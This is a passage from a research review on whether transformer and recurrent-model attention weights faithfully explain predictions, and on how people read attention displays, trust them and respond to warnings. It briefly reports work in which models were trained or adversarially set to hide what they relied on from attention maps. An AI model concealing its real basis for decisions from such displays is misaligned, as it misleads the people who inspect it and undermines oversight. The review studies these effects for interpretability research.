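where the subscript *a* marks the adversary and *b* the original model. The first term measures the distance between their predictions and the second measures how far their attention weights diverge. A larger λ rewards the adversary more for moving its attention elsewhere.

The adversary largely succeeded. For the longer film reviews, one version had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original model, and its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. Yet the two models' attention weights diverged by an average of 0.615 on the scale Jain and Wallace used, which has a maximum of 0.693. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they found it harder to manipulate across a whole model than for one text at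 a time.

They then gave the adversary's weights to the simpler network, with these F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
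| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simpler network more than the weights that network learned itself. The adversary's weights did much worse on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, the anemia dataset, partly to the few telltale words in its texts, which are hard for an adversary to avoid. They conclude that attention weights from ordinary training contain real information about which words matter.

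But the numbers for the longer reviews also support Jain and Wallace. The adversary scored 0.905, while the simpler network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The most likely reason is that the adversary's recurrent network had moved the useful information to other positions, which the simpler network could not do. A display of the adversary's weights would therefore highlight words that carry little information about the film, although the model's predictions are nearly as good as before. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such extreme cases in these models, but a user can't tell from the display which kind of model produced it.

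### How much the two sides disagree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that attention correlates poorly with the other measures in these models and that very different weights can lead to nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also write that their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful account of a decision.

They do conflict over whether weights set by hand are evidence about a trained model. The answer seems to depend on the claim being tested. Jain and Wallace's experiment refutes, for many texts, the claim that the model would have decided differently had it attended to other words. It doesn't settle whether the model used the words it attended to, since a model can use one piece of evidence even when another would have led to the same prediction.

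The rest of the disagreement is largely about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace mean a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers ask only for a plausible one, and by that standard, having several explanations for a prediction doesn't count against attention. But people who use a display to find out why a model gave an answer need a faithful explanation.

Later work cast doubt on the one result both sides had accepted. Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which Neely and others compared attention with five other attribution methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. If the other methods don't agree with each other, poor agreement with one of them is weak evidence about attention. Jain and Wallace's two measures agreed with each other fairly well, so their result is still some evidence, but they too had warned against treating either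 measure as the truth.

The answer may also depend on the task. Vashishth and others, whose work Bibal and colleagues also review, found that attention explains little when a recurrent model classifies a single text, but more when the model has to relate two texts, as in translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another. In those two-text tasks, altering the learned weights made the models significantly worse.

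Jain and Wallace's figures only partly fit this. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out was relatively high (0.43 to 0.44) when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.11 to 0.31 for question answering, which also relates two texts. Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews the same dispute in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and concludes that, because the evaluations conflict, nobody can guarantee that attention will explain predictions on a new task.

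### What changes in transformers

Almost none of this early evidence comes from transformers, and Serrano and Smith say that multi-head attention might behave differently. Bibal and colleagues found in 2022 that few papers in the debate had examined multi-head attention.

In the recurrent models, a position with zero weight contributed nothing directly to the average that the final layer received. In a transformer, a word that gets zero weight from one head can still affect the output by other routes, including through another word's vector. Suppose a model has two layers with one head each. In the first layer, "was" gives a weight of 0.8 to "dull". In the second, the final position gives 0.9 to "was" and 0.05 to "dull". If each head passed on exactly what it received and nothing else changed the vectors, at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of what reaches the final position would come from "dull",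 but the last-layer display would still show "was" as the dominant word.

Multiplying weights in this way isn't reliable, because real heads change the information they receive before passing it on. Feed-forward networks also transform the result between layers, and a later layer may cancel what an earlier head contributed. The recurrent models mixed information before their one attention layer, while a transformer mixes it again in every layer. If mixing weakens the link between weights and words, as both 2019 studies suggest, the problem could be worse in transformers.

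Different weights can also have exactly the same effect within a single head, because its output is only a weighted sum of value vectors. Suppose that someone changes each weight by a small amount δ<sub>j</sub>. The output stays the same, and the weights still sum to 1, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

If each value vector contains 64 numbers, as in the original transformer, these conditions amount to 65 equations. A row over 128 tokens has 128 weights, so there are at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output or anything that later layers compute from it, provided the changes are small enough that no weight falls below zero. Bibal and colleagues report that Brunner and others used similar reasoning to separate each row into a part that affects the output, which they call "effective attention", and a part that doesn't.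 Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection applies here too, since the model computed one particular row and not the alternatives. But a user who compares shades may be comparing differences that have no effect on the output.

A weight can also result from a decision the model has largely made already. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Bai and others on "combinatorial shortcuts". If someone adds the same few meaningless tokens, such as A, B and C, to every document, a model may learn to attend to A in positive documents and to B in negative ones. The evidence for the class comes from other words, which influence the choice between A and B through the queries and keys, and that choice then passes the class to the rest of the model. A display would show a heavy weight on A, and deleting A might even change the prediction, but A's own meaning would not explain why the model made that prediction.

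### Attention as an attribution in a large language model

Attention weights did better in a recent test on a large language model than the earlier debate would suggest. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) introduce a new attribution method and compare it with older ones, including raw attention weights. They tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, as it completed factual statements, answered questions about a passage and judged film reviews.

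For each input, they ranked the tokens by the last token's attention to them, either in the last layer or on average. They then erased tokens by replacing their initial vectors with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. If a ranking is good, this probability should fall sharply when they erase the top-ranked tokens and stay high when they erase all the others. Each score below is, in effect, the average probability after erasing the others minus the average after erasing the top-ranked tokens, across different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

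| Ranking method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

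On every task, one of the two simple attention rankings came second, behind the new method. Both did much better than the plain gradient, which Jain and Wallace had used as a standard of comparison. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, came closer to the attention rankings but beat only last-layer attention, and only on the questions. Attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's method of combining weights across layers, did worse than the raw weights on every task, and worse than a random ranking on factual statements.

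Jantsch and colleagues had no obvious reason to favor raw attention, which they describe as unreliable in their review of earlier work. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the view that attention weights carry no information about influence. The high score for questions makes sense if the model finds the answer in the passage largely by attending to it, though the test doesn't show which heads do this.

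However, this result doesn't show that the usual attention display is reliable. Jantsch and colleagues left special tokens out of the erasure for factual statements, and erased only tokens in the passage or the review for the other two tasks. The beginning-of-sequence token, which is often the strongest attention sink, therefore had no effect on the scores. In an ordinary display, it may get most of the shading. The test also uses only the ranking of tokens by attention weight. A display that gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another 0.05 would score the same as one that gives them 0.06 and 0.05, although a reader would draw very different conclusions.

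On film reviews, attention was also only modestly better than a random order, scoring 11.89 against 1.49. The best method scored 30.17, so a better ranking exists. These results are from one fairly small model, and larger models may behave differently.

The results of deletion tests also depend on how researchers erase tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that masking a token can give a different result from replacing it, so methods should be tested with identical changes. Some tests partly erase each token according to its score, which leaves more of the text intact for some methods than for others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the scores so that every method retains the same expected amount. Jantsch and colleagues avoid this problem by erasing equal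 numbers of tokens for every method. However, replacing a token's vector with zeros still gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, which may cause some of the change in its output.

### Where attention is good evidence

The least disputed use of attention weights is as a record of how a head routes information. They are the numbers the head used, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this makes attention a form of partial transparency. A developer who wants to know whether a head links verbs to their objects can read this directly from the weights, but not from a gradient for each input word. Bibal and colleagues count such findings, including Clark and colleagues' work on BERT, as explanations of how a model works in general, but say they don't meet the need for explanations of individual decisions.

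Attention weights can help a user guess which sentence affected an individual decision. In Serrano and Smith's models, removing the most attended sentence was two to five times as likely to change the decision as removing a random one. A user could test the guess by deleting that sentence and checking whether the decision changes.

Attention can be more than a first guess when designers keep a model's attention simple. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes the facts of a legal case and predicts which laws apply. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector on its own, so information can't move between sentences before the attention step. For each law, the model then computes queries from the law's text, attends to the sentences of the case with three heads and predicts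 whether the law applies. It presents the most attended sentences as its explanation. This design avoids the mixing that seems to have caused much of the trouble in the 2019 experiments. It also relates two texts to each other, as in the tasks where Vashishth and others found attention more informative.

Pawar and colleagues tested these explanations on Indian criminal cases and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In the Indian cases, the model changed 43.0% of its predictions when they removed the highlighted sentences, and it kept 70.9% when given only those sentences. These figures are encouraging because the case descriptions in both datasets usually run to dozens of sentences. However, it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to attention without knowing the results for the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

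In the European cases, the highlighted sentences alone preserved 90.2% of predictions, but removing them changed only 12.2%. Pawar and colleagues think this is because the case descriptions are long and often repeat facts. The result fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction, since a user could usually conclude that the highlighted sentences were enough for the prediction, but not that the prediction would have changed without them.

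## Do people draw false conclusions from attention displays?

An attention display can be a poor guide to a model's predictions without misleading anyone, because users may ignore it or discount the parts that look odd. Experiments with people have measured three different outcomes: whether a display helps them judge a model, whether it makes them trust the model's outputs too much, and whether it gives them a false belief about what the model used.

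Evidence for one outcome isn't evidence for the others. A display may fail to help without doing any harm. A person may accept too many of a model's answers without any belief about which words produced them. Someone else may wrongly believe that a model relied on a full stop and still judge its answers as well as before.

The displays differ too. Some researchers showed people a transformer's attention weights. Others used similar-looking displays of word weights from a simpler model, gradient-based scores or random numbers. The results from these other displays are evidence about how people read shading, and only indirectly about attention weights.

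### Does an attention map help people judge a model?

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) built a transformer for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about images. The model divides an image into a grid of 49 cells and processes them as tokens, together with 36 detected objects and the words of the question. The attention map was a heatmap over the image that showed the average attention weight each cell received from all tokens, across all 12 heads of the last layer.

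Crowdworkers saw an image and a question and judged whether the model would answer correctly, with a bonus based on their accuracy. One group also saw the attention map, while another saw no explanation. The group with the map was right in 56.87% of 3,000 judgements, compared with 57.18% of 3,300 for the group without it. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

This difference is too small to be evidence of harm. Chance could easily produce a gap of 2.5 percentage points between groups of this size, even if all the judgements were independent. The real margin of error is probably wider, because several people judged each question. A small benefit or harm is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

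Ray and colleagues nevertheless argue that the maps misled people. They measured each map's relevance, defined as its rank correlation with a record of where other people had looked to answer the same question. People expected a correct answer more often when the map's relevance was high, but relevance was a poor guide to whether this model was right. It averaged 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong.

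In one example, a model had to identify the kind of truck in an image. It answered "pickup", but the truck was a dump truck. The attention map highlighted the truck, so a user would have seen attention in the right place and had no sign of the mistake.

Relevance hardly differed between right and wrong answers, so if people had relied mainly on it, their accuracy should have fallen towards 50%. It didn't fall, so the maps probably changed few judgements, or improved about as many as they worsened. The link between relevance and people's expectations may also have another cause, since a question about one large, obvious object could both produce a relevant map and seem easy even without the map.

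Ray and colleagues report people's accuracy separately for the questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly. These figures also give the share of cases in which people expected a correct answer:

| What people saw | Expected a correct answer when the model was right | Expected a correct answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.0% | 50.7% | 57.2% |
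| Ordinary attention map | 63.2% | 50.4% | 56.9% |
| Attention from a selected head, with an error map | 59.5% | 39.6% | 60.0% |
| Map trained to imitate human attention, with an error map | 65.2% | 44.9% | 60.1% |

People with the ordinary attention map expected correct answers about as often as people without it (first two rows), so the map didn't increase their trust overall. It may have shifted their trust towards the wrong cases, but the only evidence for that is the correlation with relevance. The experiment mainly shows that the map didn't help.

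### Adding a map of likely errors

Ray and colleagues proposed the error maps in the last two rows as a remedy. They trained an additional network to predict whether the model would answer a question incorrectly, using the image, the question, the model's attention weights and its scores for the possible answers. These predictions are right about 70% of the time. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the image regions that most support a particular output. The resulting map highlights the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. In the truck example, it highlights the truck, which suggests to the user that the model may have misidentified it.

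People who saw an error map with an attention map were somewhat better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones than people who saw no maps. The gap between the table's two middle columns, which measures this ability, was 20 percentage points with the maps and 13 without. The group with the selected head recognised 60.4% of the model's failures, compared with 49.3% in the group without maps. But it also recognised fewer of the model's successes (59.5% against 64.0%), so part of the improvement on failures came from people being more sceptical in general.

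Ray and colleagues claim that their explanations improved people's understanding by "an expected 30%". They don't explain how they calculated this number, and it doesn't match the overall results. Accuracy rose from 57.18% to 60.00% in one group and 60.13% in the other, a gain of about 3 percentage points. That is about 5% of the original accuracy, or about 40% of the 7.18 points by which people originally beat guessing. The 30% may refer to subsets of questions with especially helpful maps.

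The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the error maps, because the two groups saw different attention maps as well. One group saw the weights of a single head, which the researchers had selected because its relevance differed more between right answers (0.35) and wrong ones (0.31). The other group saw a map that the additional network had learned to draw by imitating human attention. That map's relevance was much higher both when the model was right (0.57) and when it was wrong (0.54), so the more plausible map was not much more informative about errors.

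If the additional network's accuracy of about 70% holds for these questions, a user who simply followed its prediction would do well above the 60% that people achieved with the maps. Telling users how likely an error is may be more useful than showing them where it might come from.

A display can also provide this information without being faithful. Ray and colleagues describe a contrived map that highlights the centre of the image when the additional network predicts success and random regions when it predicts failure. On their automatic measure of helpfulness, this map scored 14.51 and the ordinary attention map scored 0.4. The measure is based on how clearly relevance differs between right and wrong answers. The contrived map closely resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, which highlights sensible words only when its answer is right.

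### Faster answers and low ratings

*Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) found a modest advantage for attention displays in an experiment with 100 employees of a data science consultancy. Fifty judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the other fifty sorted film descriptions by genre. Each person labelled 100 texts in which words were shaded blue. The shading was based on attention weights, one of two common attribution methods (LIME and SHAP) or random numbers.

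Bhan and colleagues took the attention weights from the last layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers. For each word, they averaged the weight from the classification token at the start of the input over all the heads in that layer.

| Task | Time with attention shading | Time with random shading | Accuracy with attention shading | Accuracy with random shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
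| Positive or negative review | 10.52 s | 11.21 s | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| First pair of genres | 9.13 s | 8.79 s | 80.9% | 79.9% |
| Second pair of genres | 10.85 s | 12.28 s | 85.9% | 83.0% |

People were significantly faster with attention shading than with random shading, by 0.7 seconds in the first task and 1.4 seconds in the last. LIME and SHAP gave broadly similar results. So the attention weights must have picked out some words that people found useful for the same task.

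However, nobody in the experiment saw plain text, so attention shading may have helped people, or random shading may have distracted them. Bhan and colleagues also included only texts that the model had classified correctly, where words that support the model's prediction also support the right answer. The same display could mislead people when the model is wrong, and this experiment could not detect that.

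Experts were less impressed by attention weights in a more demanding setting. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts classified research articles by study type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. Each expert labelled 200 articles, giving 1,000 records. The experts saw each article's abstract, the label predicted by a transformer called XLNet, and the model's probability for that label. In three of the four display conditions, they also saw how much attention each word received, averaged over the last layer's heads.

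After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had been, from 1 to 5. Mean ratings for the highlighted words were at most about 3 and often close to 2. Mean ratings for the predicted probability were above 4 for every type of article.

One likely reason is that the model was very accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.97, so an expert who saw a confident label had little need for further evidence. But ratings of helpfulness can't show whether the highlighted words improved the experts' decisions, or whether the experts believed anything false about the model. With only five participants, one person's preferences could also have changed the averages substantially.

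### How to read a finding of no benefit

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, reached a much broader conclusion than either of these studies. They recruited 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool and divided them into nine groups. The model was VGG-16, an image classifier given the task of identifying bird species. Participants first saw its predictions on some images, with or without explanations, and then judged which images it would classify correctly.

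Five groups saw heatmaps made with CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or SmoothGrad. These methods find important regions or pixels by using the network's internal signals, altering parts of the image or averaging gradients over noisy copies of it. None of these groups did significantly better than the group without explanations. The heatmaps' usefulness ratings were only 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

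Akula and Zhu's main measures, which they call trust and reliance, are based on how well people anticipated the model's successes and failures, so a group that trusted the model blindly would not score well. The lack of improvement is evidence that the heatmaps didn't help, but not that they created misplaced trust.

With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, though it did detect larger ones. People did significantly better with explanations based on concepts such as stripes, and with explanations that showed what change to an image would change the prediction, than with the heatmaps.

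The result is weak evidence about attention weights, despite the paper's title. VGG-16 is a convolutional network and has no attention heads. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heatmap that highlights important parts of an image. Their finding belongs with other evidence about heatmaps, and would apply to displays of attention weights only if people read both kinds of display in the same way.

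Another possibility is that people in such experiments barely look at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid a check inside one of its AI explanations to test whether people were reading carefully, and 87% of the participants shown the check missed it. The paper concludes that most people did not read every explanation in detail, but acknowledges that the check was too well hidden. In all these cases, the AI's suggestion agreed with the participant's own first choice, so there was little reason to study the explanation.

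A study may thus find no benefit because the display contains nothing useful, because people didn't use it, or because its helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. Making the display faithful would solve only the first of these problems.

### Can highlights create misplaced trust?

The clearest evidence that highlights can create unjustified trust comes from a task in which people can't easily check the answer. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, people were right only 51.1% of the time, compared with 87% for the model, a linear classifier with a fixed weight for each word.

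Lai and Tan assigned 80 people to each version of the task, and each person judged 20 reviews. Some people saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw ten shaded words, either those with the largest weights in the model or random ones. People followed the prediction 78.7% of the time when the shaded words had the largest weights and 73.4% of the time when they were random. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate for people who saw only the prediction.

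Random highlights contain no information about why the model made its prediction, so they gave people no good reason to trust it more. The extra trust helped in this task because the model was much more accurate than the people. People's accuracy rose from 61.9% with the prediction alone to 72.5% with the real highlights. If the model had been less accurate than the people, following it more often would have lowered their accuracy.

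The figures also show how often people followed the model when it was wrong. Suppose that people with the real highlights followed a share *r* of its correct predictions and a share *w* of its incorrect ones. They were right when they followed a correct prediction or rejected an incorrect one, so

$$0.87r + 0.13(1-w) = 0.725$$

They followed the model 78.7% of the time, so

$$0.87r + 0.13w = 0.787$$

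Solving gives *r* ≈ 0.79 and *w* ≈ 0.74, so people accepted about 79% of the model's correct predictions and 74% of its mistakes. This is overreliance, though the prediction itself presumably caused much of it. The highlights were faithful in that they showed words with large weights in a simple model, but people still couldn't use them to recognise most of its errors.

These results don't show that attention displays have the same effect. In Ray and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary attention map barely changed people's expectations of the model. Heatmaps can even reduce trust, as Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada found in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023). They analysed data from 209 people who used an AI system to judge either whether a body shape was obese or whether a person in a photograph looked drowsy. Some also saw heatmaps, which the researchers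 made with Grad-CAM but described as showing the AI's attention.

In the drowsiness task, the harder of the two, showing the heatmaps reduced people's trust when they saw the AI's answer and had to accept or reject it. But trust was higher when the heatmaps were ones that a separate group of people rated as easier to interpret. The analysis accounted for the AI's accuracy, so this effect doesn't seem to be only a response to better answers.

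The two studies' results may be consistent if people trust a display more when it looks plausible, but differ in how well they can judge plausibility. In the drowsiness task, anyone can see that a patch of background has little to do with whether someone is tired. People who can't recognise a fake hotel review may be unable to tell that a highlighted word is irrelevant. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways.

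The effect of an attention display on trust may depend on which words it highlights. Highlighting relevant words could make people trust wrong answers, while highlighting a separator or a full stop could make them distrust a model that works well.

### What people think the model used

To find out whether a display gives people false beliefs about a model, researchers need to ask people what they think the model used. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from English reviews, with words shaded in different strengths of red. They told the crowdworkers that the shading explained a model's judgement of whether the text was positive or negative. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7.

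The shading showed random scores that no model had produced, yet it influenced people's ratings far more than any other factor Schuff and colleagues measured. People rated darker words as more important in almost every part of the range.

This comes close to showing that people held a false belief, but some may only have reported what the colours were supposed to mean. One participant gave a darkly shaded word the highest rating and pointed out that the instructions equated redness with influence. A person who answers this way has read the display correctly, and the mistake is in the claim that the shading shows importance. An attention display has the same fault if its legend or design presents attention weights as the importance of words.

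People's ratings depended only partly on the shading. Among equally shaded words, they gave higher ratings to those with a strongly positive or negative meaning. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people were partly judging what mattered to them, which is easier than judging what mattered to the model.

One participant couldn't see why a red full stop would be important and rated it only 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Some users may therefore discount an attention sink without any help, even when it dominates the display. That would protect them from a false belief when the sink contributes little. But it would also lead them to dismiss a real influence if the model had learned to use punctuation as a clue.

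Other comments show that people judged colours relative to each other. One participant gave the word "Best" a low rating because other words in the sentence had deeper shades. People also seemed to treat very pale words as uncoloured, although a small score is not zero. In the ratings, too, people judged a word less important when it ranked lower within its sentence, even when the strength of colour was the same.

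Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task. They also tested real scores from integrated gradients with 60 people, who each saw three kinds of display. Colour strength and word length affected ratings in every experiment. In the first English experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may make it look more important.

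In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) collected importance ratings from 100 crowdworkers for words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. They found that the shading of neighbouring words also affected how important a word seemed, even after they accounted for the word's own shading.

With random scores, the direction of the effect depended on whether the two words formed a common phrase. If "New" was darker than "York", people tended to rate "York" as more important than its own colour suggested, provided its colour was neither very strong nor very weak. A dark neighbour that didn't belong to the same phrase made the word seem less important. With SHAP scores, by contrast, the word on the right within a phrase shifted the rating in either direction.

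Jacovi and colleagues stress that their results apply to their setting and prove only that such effects exist. The results still challenge the assumption that users accurately perceive the values that the colours represent. Even if attention weights measured importance perfectly, people could draw false conclusions about individual words from an accurate display.

### Colours or bars

Drawing the same scores differently can reduce some of these errors. Schuff and colleagues found that replacing coloured words with bar charts removed the influence of word length. They also found that adjusting the colours to compensate for people's predicted over- and underestimates reduced the tendency for ratings to change during the experiment.

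The medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study, however, disliked bars. They viewed attention weights displayed as background colours, as darker or lighter text, or as horizontal bars under the words. For systematic reviews, they gave background colours an average helpfulness rating of 2.58 and bars 1.75. For randomised trials, they gave darker or lighter text an average of 2.34 and bars 1.62.

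Carvallo and colleagues had expected bars to do better, because people can compare lengths more precisely than shades. But precision may not matter much to someone who wants to scan an abstract for a few useful words. The experts also rated their mental effort and frustration on scales where lower scores are better:

| Display | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 27.8 |
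| Background colour | 37.2 | 30.3 |
| Darker or lighter text | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 49.4 |

The experts found background colour the least mentally demanding and plain text the least frustrating. They also thought they performed best with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this is because the experts already knew the standard interface. With five people and widely varying scores, these differences are only suggestive.

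The two studies are compatible because one measured how people perceived importance and the other measured what they found helpful. People may prefer a display that they read less accurately, so designers who choose a display by asking users which one they like could make false beliefs more likely. If the underlying scores don't measure importance, a more precise display will help people read the scores but still mislead them about importance.

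### From shaded words to attention sinks

Pruthi and others (2020) trained models to hide their reliance on gendered words from attention maps. The experiment shows that an attention display can give people false beliefs about what a model used, but it doesn't show how often that happens with models that weren't trained to hide anything.

The experiments with ordinary attention weights didn't directly test whether people draw false conclusions from them. Ray and colleagues asked people whether the model would be right, Bhan and colleagues asked them to label texts, and Carvallo and colleagues asked them how helpful the weights were. None asked which parts of the input people thought the model had used. That people form false beliefs about ordinary models is therefore inferred from the findings that they largely take shading as a sign of importance and that attention weights often disagree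 with other measures of importance. The inference that attention weights lead people to misplace trust in a model is weaker, because the evidence comes from other kinds of highlights and the effect on trust varied.

The inference is plausible for sinks, but the obvious error may not be the most likely one. Given the invented review "The film was dull", a user might conclude that the beginning-of-sequence token determined the verdict. But one participant discounted the red full stop, which suggests that some people would find that conclusion hard to believe.

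Users may find it easier to conclude that "dull" hardly mattered. If colour strength is proportional to weight, "dull" is only an eighth as strong as the sink, so a user who compares the colours will see a pale word with nothing odd enough about it to raise suspicion. Yet in that example "dull" can change the head's output more than any other token. A dark full stop right after "dull" could make the problem worse, because Jacovi and colleagues found that a word seems less important when a neighbour outside its phrase is darker.

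Ray and colleagues, Carvallo and colleagues and Bhan and colleagues did not compare sink-dominated displays with others, so their results can't confirm or rule out this effect. Researchers could test for it directly by showing one group reviews with a sink-dominated display and another group the same reviews as plain text. Both groups would predict which word, if removed, would change the model's verdict most, and the researchers would check by removing each word in turn. If the first group did worse, the display would have misled them about the model. If participants also rated each word's importance, their ratings would show whether they had overestimated the sink or overlooked the words that mattered.

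## Does a warning beside the display prevent false conclusions?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a warning beside an attention display leads users to draw fewer false conclusions from it. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from studies of chatbots, fact-checking, skin images and mazes. Most of these studies measured whether people accepted an AI's answer, not what they believed about how the model had reached it. They suggest that general disclaimers achieve little. Warnings about a particular kind of error look more promising, especially when people can easily check for that error.

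### Four kinds of warning

Take the invented review "The film was dull" again, with the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of it. One head's attention row gives BOS 0.80, "dull" 0.10 and the other three words 0.10 between them. A tool could leave this display unchanged and add any of the following:

| Kind of warning | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Attention is not explanation." |
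| Specific caveat | "The first token receives a large share of attention in most texts. Its weight here does not mean that it mattered to the verdict." |
| Instruction before use | "Compare the displays for 'The film was dull' and 'The film was brilliant'. The first token is the darkest in both, although the verdicts are opposite." |
| Judgement before viewing | "Which word would change the verdict if you deleted it? Choose one before you open the display." |

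The general disclaimer leaves the user the most to work out, because it doesn't identify what is wrong with the shading. A cautious user might halve every weight, but BOS would then count for 0.40 and "dull" for 0.05, so BOS would still seem eight times as important. A user who ignores the display avoids that mistake but also misses that this head probably takes little information from the words of the review.

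The specific caveat prevents the false conclusion that BOS decided the verdict, but not the opposite mistake of thinking that "dull" hardly mattered because it is pale. A second sentence, such as "A pale word may have affected the verdict more than a dark one", could address that mistake, but the user would still have to find out which pale word did, if any.

A specific caveat must also be true of the model. "The first token did not matter" would be too strong, because in some models the sink makes the largest contribution in many heads. The sample wording only warns against an inference, so it holds whether or not the sink contributed. A caveat about the first token would also be useless beside a BERT display in which separator tokens receive the most attention, so the designer has to know where a model's sinks usually are.

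Instructions given before use can include an example, but the user then has to remember it and recognise the same pattern when the dark token is a full stop in the middle of a text. Instructions also have limited influence on how people read shading. Schuff and colleagues told people what the colours meant, but word length still affected their ratings.

Users who commit to a judgement about the model before seeing the display can compare their own answer with what the display shows. If the two differ, users must decide whether they misjudged the model or the display misled them.

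### Disclaimers that people ignore or overapply

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with errors in AI advice. They distinguish between whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects what they do, which such studies often treat as the same thing. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed, although they are among the easiest for an organisation to add.

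In two of the experiments in the review, warnings failed in different ways. Kıyak and others showed medical students the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the students followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no notice. Spearing and others tested warnings about the source of the information. These made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. A user of an attention display could likewise agree that attention is not explanation and still believe that BOS decided the verdict.

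In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found a third problem. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw only the advice, and another saw it with a permanent disclaimer that encouraged them to verify it. A third group saw the advice with its uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that left the answer implicit.

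All three changes could reduce overreliance, but they tended to reduce reliance on good advice too, and people did not become much better at telling which advice to accept. The disclaimer improved their choices on the logic questions but not on the jars. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

Highlighting the uncertain words had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less than ordinary advice. Bo and colleagues point out that users can interpret such highlights only if they know what kind of uncertainty the colours represent. Similarly, users of an attention display need to know what a weight measures to make much sense of a warning about weights.

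A general disclaimer on an attention display, such as "Attention is not explanation", could be even less useful, because a user might take a warning about the display as a reason to doubt the prediction. The model may be right that the review is negative even if the display is misleading.

### Telling people how a system fails

The closest evidence about a warning on highlights comes from *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 predictions from an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in images of moles. Each case came with a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heatmap, made with integrated gradients, of the pixels that most influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it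 was.

Before the task, the researchers gave five groups different introductions:

- one group saw no example predictions;
- one saw two confident predictions;
- one saw two unconfident predictions;
- one saw a confident and an unconfident prediction;
- one saw both of those and a warning about the system's limitations.

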